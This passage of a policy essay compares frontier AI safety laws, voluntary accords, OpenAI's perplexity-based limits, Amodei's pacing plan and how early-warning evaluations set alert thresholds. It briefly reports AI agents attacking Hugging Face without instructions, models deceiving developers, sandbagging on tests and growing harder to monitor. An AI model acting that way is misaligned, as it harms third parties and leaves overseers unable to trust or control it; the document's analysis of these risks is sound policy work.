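Three of the four require somebody to have suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, California's law would not require the developer to report the theft, whereas the EU's Code would require a report within five days. A report would be most useful at that stage, while the authorities could still prepare for misuse of the stolen model.

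The fourth kind is the closest the American laws come to an early-warning trigger based on behaviour, but it is narrow. If the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether the model had deceived the company itself and how much that deception had raised the risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests might not apply, since a test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit deception. But OpenAI would be the first to judge all these points.

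The state can also find out from whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel, give them monthly updates and pass their reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An engineer on a product team who found a dangerous result would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

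California added two laws on outside assessment on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405's author compared AI audits to financial audits, which help investors trust a company's accounts, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. But companies have financial audits partly because the law requires them, and the two California laws appear mainly to regulate assessors, without obliging developers to hire one.

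### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The ban would have been a legal tripwire based on danger, though a vague one, since developers and prosecutors could easily have disagreed about what was "unreasonable".

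Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and replaced most of the text with California's. Her objection was fair, but the legislature could have met it by defining "unreasonable risk" instead of leaving developers to set the thresholds.

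The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue triggers and list of incidents as SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until its investigation is complete. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

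New York kept one outright prohibition, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The prohibition covers even harmless models, but a developer that has filed and paid may train a dangerous one if its own framework allows it.

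The new regulator, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements without new legislation. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to review those standards every year. This would give the state some control over where the thresholds lie.

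Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and any departures from its duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

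The audit should make it harder for a company to claim that it follows a framework it ignores. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which requires only that the company describe its thresholds and keep to its framework. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its thresholds were far too high.

Illinois also protects whistleblowers, unlike New York. Its law requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 contains nearly the same provisions, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. The audit is the larger difference between Illinois and California.

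### The laws compared

The Illinois penalties in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Incident deadline | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate and reduce systemic risks | 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
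| California SB 53 (in effect since 1 January 2026) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; for a framework, also more than $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General; the new state office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
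| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and an annual audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

All four of these laws use compute to decide who has duties. None contains a capability threshold like those in company frameworks, such as the ability to enable a novice to make a weapon. The three states leave it to the developer to decide what is dangerous. The EU mostly does the same, but the Commission can disagree and order a model off the market.

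The penalties also differ greatly in size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. California's fines could add up over several violations, but the act does not specify how to count them. The American fines alone are unlikely to matter much to a developer deciding whether to delay a major release. The prospect of a public lawsuit, which might force the company to hand over internal test results, may matter more.

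Private citizens generally cannot enforce these laws themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's act has no explicit bar, but only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties, and employees can sue only over retaliation.

### Is compute still a good trigger?

A compute threshold depends on a stable relationship between training compute and ability, which has weakened. In September 2025, the research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI had found that extra compute improved its models more in the later stages of training, where a model practises reasoning, than in the initial training on text.

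Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe how developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, both by refining them and by letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer. The computing power used to answer questions doesn't count towards the training total, so a customer who pays for longer reasoning can get more out of a model than one would expect from its training compute.

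Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three. After three years it would be below both the EU and American thresholds, with the same ability to do harm.

Some dangerous models are likely to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The definition covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so it would exclude a specialised biological design tool, however much compute was used to train it. It also excludes a large frontier developer's smaller models, even if one of them is unusually good at hacking.

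Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this if compute serves only as a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. In that role, compute has practical advantages over a capability test. A company can calculate it before training begins, and small developers can tell at once that the law does not affect them. Compute is also difficult to understate, whereas a model might underperform on a capability test. It does well on three criteria that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider when recommending annual updates to the law's definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

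Epoch also expected the dip with GPT-5 to be temporary, because OpenAI could not keep scaling up only the later stages of training and was building far larger data centres. If so, the leading developers will keep crossing the thresholds. The more serious problem is likely to be models from other developers that reach the same abilities a year or two later with much less compute.

The EU is better prepared for this because the Commission can designate such a model individually. In California, the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to amend the law. According to the findings in SB 53, smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks, and new legislation may then be necessary. Until such legislation passes, the developer of such a model has no duties under the act.

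### The case for voluntary rules

Opponents of legislation argue that it is too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. Illinois will start requiring audits almost 18 months after its governor signed the law. Anthropic revised its policy four times in less than five months in 2026. If a legislature had written the thresholds of early 2025 into law, it would now be enforcing tests that some developers have abandoned as uninformative.

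This argument is strong against detailed capability thresholds in a statute, but weaker against the laws that states have passed, which let developers update their own thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. On this view, SB 53 is deliberately vague because the legislature does not yet know where to put the thresholds, and incident reports and published assessments should help it find out. But the evidence may arrive only after a disaster, particularly since most of the reportable incidents involve someone getting hurt.

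Opponents also complain about the number of different rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the law "another unique state standard", pointing to its 72-hour deadline. But the three states share their main definitions almost word for word. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the other two largely followed it. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and commissions an annual audit would meet most of the requirements in all three. The burden would grow if more states set their own thresholds, as New York's May 2026 bill would allow.

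The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so companies face no penalty under the accord for breaking it.

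The accord has some advantages over the state laws. It took effect without a year of drafting, applies across the country and includes an outside auditor, which neither California nor New York requires. It could also gain some legal force indirectly. If a company wrote its promises under the accord into its published framework, California could fine it for breaking them, though the company could avoid this by leaving them out.

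OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless supported the Illinois bill, and Amodei has published principles for legislation. Their support is some evidence that the state laws are workable, but also that the laws require little that the largest developers were not already doing.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, or forbid the states to regulate without putting anything in their place. It tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California acted, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The White House then issued an executive order against such laws. IAPP describes the order as relying on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. State legislators have continued anyway. When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that California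 was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. That exemption covers only incident reports, so a developer using it would still have to publish and follow its framework. A federal statute could remove that duty too. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but can direct government lawyers to challenge it, and the duties it imposes on developers remain in force unless a court blocks them.

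## The case for limits that bind all developers

State laws and company frameworks both leave some developers free to continue when others stop. Suppose one developer halts training because its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and a rival releases an equivalent model three months later. The public gains three months of protection, while the developer that stopped loses customers and perhaps its influence on the rest of the industry. Supporters of common limits conclude that a tripwire has to apply to every developer able to cross it.

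When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026, the company suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

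Kaplan's claim is too strong for some dangers. One company's restraint does little to prevent criminals from misusing a public model once an equivalent is on sale, but a company that stops training also removes its own chance of losing control of a model. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of a catastrophic accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%. If one developer stops and the others do not change their behaviour, the chance falls to 7.8%, which is a real benefit but leaves most of the danger in place.

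### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) says he thinks that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, produces the intelligence and that later techniques mostly harness it. Progress in prediction should therefore be a good guide to when new abilities will appear, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

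He supported this with OpenAI's own scores, which developers usually keep secret. The table is based on The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower scores are better.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
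| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | Further new abilities expected, nature unknown |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would emerge at which score. OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to emerge. Unlike a capability threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't require anyone to name the dangerous ability first, so it could stop a developer before the developer discovers what the danger is.

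He also thinks there is little time. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and after one upgrade they began answering them one after another. Pachocki expects something similar could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026, though the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment and only partly to automation. AI should help with monitoring and alignment too, but he doubts this work will keep up.

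Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit, with more to follow, and on a concrete milestone that developers must reach before they exceed that first limit. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea into a company statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this focus because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

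The statement also calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. These limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, since people might be unable to control something they cannot understand. Unlike these limits, a company's present tripwires generally stop applying once its safeguards are good enough.

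### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in tokens. At each point, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, in text it did not see during training. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*)

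Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.04. Perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* notes that the lowest possible value is 1, for a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1.

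OpenAI reports the average before the last step, so this model's log-perplexity is 1.04. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 47%. That modest-looking change separates the original ChatGPT from a model that solves open problems in mathematics. A limit would need at least two decimal places, and small measurement errors would matter.

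Perplexity has two advantages over the compute thresholds now in law. A developer can calculate it during pretraining, and it improves when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes the second point. He is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing AI, but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

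### How the scores could mislead

Perplexity does not capture capabilities gained after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining, put its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep building more capable models. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect these later gains.

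Comparing developers is also difficult. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model trained on different kinds of code might score worse on this sample, and so appear further from the limit than it was. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

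Even on the same text, a model's score depends on how it divides the text into tokens. In the example above, the model divided the passage into four tokens and gave it a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/64. If a second model gives the passage the same probability but divides it into six tokens, its perplexity is 64<sup>1/6</sup>, or 2, against 2.83 for the first model, although both predicted the passage equally well. Lambert therefore warns against comparing models with different vocabularies in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. An agreement could avoid the problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but differences in training data would be harder to correct.

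Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of what people write is impossible to predict. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's sample were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest possible score to bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

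A model's perplexity score does not show whether it is dangerous. Google DeepMind researchers, whom PYMNTS also cites, object that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. A model trained mainly on biology might predict code badly and still help someone make a weapon. Perplexity seems best suited to measuring general progress, with separate tests for particular threats.

OpenAI has not proposed a number or a date for the first limit. It also has not specified the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report cited by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until there is a number, the proposal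 does not require OpenAI or anyone else to stop.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

OpenAI's proposal followed one from its main rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

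He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying alignment on them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The value of a slowdown therefore depends on what developers do with the time.

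The plan has three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Amodei regards it as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

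Rivals who agree to delay their products may break competition law, so the second step would need an antitrust waiver from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Infobae also observes that Anthropic's only unconditional commitment in the essay was to let others watch, because any slowing depended on other people.

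### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation. Its five principles are:

1. requirements to assess risk;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

A federal law like this would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect, because a developer acting in bad faith could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another for its own use.

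The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Congress would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model could help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delay would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

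A required wait between models would slow development little while progress depends on people, and much more if self-improvement takes off. Suppose a model takes 120 days to build its successor. A 60-day wait makes the cycle 180 days, which is 50% longer, though the delay would probably be smaller in practice because people and older models can keep working during the wait. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make each cycle 70 days, seven times as long. At most, a developer could complete about six cycles a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

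But the waiting period limits only the number of steps, and one step could still be very large. The law would also need to define what counts as a new model. Developers that update a model continuously, or describe a major improvement as a minor version, could argue that the wait had never begun. A perplexity limit would restrict how far a model could advance, so the two proposals might work better together.

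### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. On the same assumptions as before, this wait would allow up to 26 cycles a year, so it is better understood as a trial than as a serious limit on the pace of development, and Amodei calls it an experiment.

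Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. Freedom Bunker reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

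Outsiders have no good way to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The distinction is often unclear. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

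There is some independent reason to believe that the training delay happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. Anthropic also said in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

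The cost of the delay to Anthropic is harder to judge. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, so customers still had new products. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the dates and inspect how staff used a new model, if they had enough access and permission to publish.

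### Agreements between governments

A limit that binds only American developers leaves China free to overtake them. In the September essay, Amodei described four levels of international agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought this limit was barely possible and compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

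The New Indian Express finds the comparison weak because a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from the outside like one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be a better precedent. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, and allowed underground tests, which they could not detect. On this reasoning, an AI agreement should begin with things inspectors can observe, such as stocks of advanced chips, large data centres and the electricity they use.

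The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 would require developers to get approval for training above a set amount of compute, which is an observable quantity. Auditors would examine developers' models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. This is a tripwire in the full sense, because someone other than the developer decides when to stop. However, it would have the weaknesses of compute thresholds, and governments would have to give foreign-linked assessors power over companies they regard as strategic assets.

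The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Possible red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Such a prohibition is easier to explain to the public than a compute limit and does not require predicting what a training run will produce. But it works as an early warning only if governments also agree on signs that a system is approaching the line.

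Whether rivals will accept an agreement depends on what they expect from winning. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised by The New Indian Express, models a race between a leader and a laggard, whose choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some cases both pause or both race. In others, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

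Amodei proposes to deal with the sprinting laggard by restricting China's access to chips and protecting American models from theft and unauthorised copying. In the preprint's model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China may do more to bring about an agreement than export controls. The controls could still provide more time by widening the gap between the two countries. The United States and China have taken a first step by planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

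### The objection that tripwires come too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied the dangers of superhuman AI, and the campaign group PauseAI think development should stop now. On this view, a conditional limit lets developers continue until something shows that they should already have stopped.

One argument is that the warning may not come in time. Pachocki expects the next improvement in perplexity to bring unknown abilities, and he expects methods for auditing alignment to get worse. Someone who accepts both predictions could reasonably ask why developers should proceed even as far as the first limit.

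*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, by Michael Dickens, suggests that people should imagine the commitments they would have written several years ago and then keep them. Models have since gained abilities that would once have seemed alarming enough to justify a pause. Because the change was gradual, people got used to each step and raised their bar for what counts as dangerous. The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives this argument some support. But some early fears were probably wrong, and a threshold written with less knowledge should not bind people merely because it is older.

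A halt would need a global agreement. Its supporters have in mind a coalition led by the United States and China, which would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to verify the cap, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems. The research ban is necessary because better algorithms would otherwise allow capped training runs to produce steadily more powerful systems, but it would be the most intrusive part to enforce.

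Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the public would lose large benefits, and he believes careful developers can make AI safe. Mowshowitz replies that only the first of these objections depends on who takes part, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Whether such a pause would be desirable is probably the central disagreement. People who expect developers to solve the safety problems with an extra year or two will prefer pacing, while those who don't will want to stop until there is a solution.

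### The case against slowing down

Opponents of any slowdown mostly cite competition with China. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a one-year lead after four.

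That is the worst case, because research would continue during the wait. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment so that the slowdown does not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But those controls make it harder to persuade Beijing to cooperate. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A proposal for common limits is likely to draw that reaction when its proponent is also trying to widen their own side's lead.

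Some critics distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects the largest developers to write the rules and keep others out. The waiting period might be less vulnerable to this than a licensing system. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's rule does, a smaller company still catching up would not have to wait. The agency's power to extend the wait is more open to abuse, so the law would need to state the grounds for using it.

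Google's position shows that developers can agree in principle without agreeing on a common limit. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September essay, as did Altman and Elon Musk. Google then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its staff had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. None of the three companies had broken an agreement, because they had not yet agreed on a limit.

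## Can tests give warning before a threshold is crossed?

A capability limit gives early warning only if some test detects the ability before the model becomes dangerous, whether a company, a legislature or a treaty sets the limit. People who want thresholds fixed in advance think developers can leave enough margin for error. Those who prefer to judge overall risk think the tests are too unreliable to support a fixed rule, and supporters of an immediate halt expect the warning to come too late. The American state laws mostly don't settle the question, because they leave the tests to developers.

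### How an early-warning test works

Evaluators start from a route to harm and look for a step that most attackers cannot get past today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls such a step a bottleneck. They then choose a proxy task, a harmless one that needs a similar skill, such as finding out why a virology experiment failed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tasks at and near the critical level of difficulty, so that the results show how far the model is from that level.

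The developer then chooses the score that will raise the alert, often using a human expert as the reference point. If a novice using the model still does much worse than someone with a relevant PhD, the bottleneck is probably still there. The Forum points out that this comparison assumes help below expert level adds little risk.

Some tests take much more time and money than others. Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer considers safe takes a few days, and testing for bottlenecks takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. Uplift trials, in which people attempt safe versions of an attack's steps, give the most direct evidence, but they are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically, not for every model. Most early warnings therefore have to come from the quicker, less expensive tests, and developers learn only later, if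 at all, whether those tests measured the right thing.

### How wide the buffer has to be

Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. A simple calculation shows how low such an alert has to be. As an illustration, suppose that ability doubles every four months and that the developer tests every three. Four months is also how long the tasks that leading models can complete took to double in length on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of

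2<sup>3/4</sup> = 1.68

The alert must be low enough that a model scoring just under it at one test will still be below the danger level at the next. The alert can therefore be no higher than 1/1.68, or roughly 60%, of the danger level.

The developer also has to allow for better elicitation. Users often get more out of a model in the months after its release, as they find better prompts and build better tools. An attacker might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, even if each would fail the test alone. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than a developer puts into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder than Google does. If better elicitation could add another factor of 1.5, the buffer has to cover a factor of 2.52, and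 the alert falls to about 40%.

It also seems reasonable to allow for the time needed to install safeguards, which might be two months, and for error in the test score. METR reports that the confidence intervals on its measurements often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Each row of the table adds one allowance to those above it.

| Allowance | Total factor | Highest safe alert, as a share of the danger level |
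|---|---|---|
| Three months of growth | 1.68 | 59% |
| Elicitation that adds 1.5 times | 2.52 | 40% |
| Two months to install safeguards | 3.57 | 28% |
| A score that may be half the true ability | 7.14 | 14% |

If the last three allowances proved unnecessary, an alert at 14% would come about 11 months before the model reached the danger level. That may be acceptable if an alert only starts preparations, but a developer that had to restrict its product at every alert would have good reason to dispute the assumptions.

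The buffer also fails if progress speeds up. Suppose the developer has set its alert at 40% of the danger level, and the doubling time then falls from four months to two. If elicitation also improves by the expected 1.5 times, a model could score just below the alert and reach the danger level about six weeks later. Progress may already have sped up in this way. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models' results on its cyber tasks had exceeded its earlier trend.

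The calculation requires a scale on which twice the score means twice the ability. The length of the tasks a model can complete comes fairly close, but scores on biology questions don't, since a model that answers 80% of them correctly isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that answers 40%. A developer can still set an alert on such a test but can't easily tell how much time the alert provides.

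### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model fails a task in 10 independent runs out of 10. Its true success rate, *p*, could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. This limit is the rate at which 10 failures in a row would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.26

Karnofsky's suggested tripwire for biological weapons was a more than 10% chance of success. Ruling out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Measuring very high success rates takes a similar number of tests. To find the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

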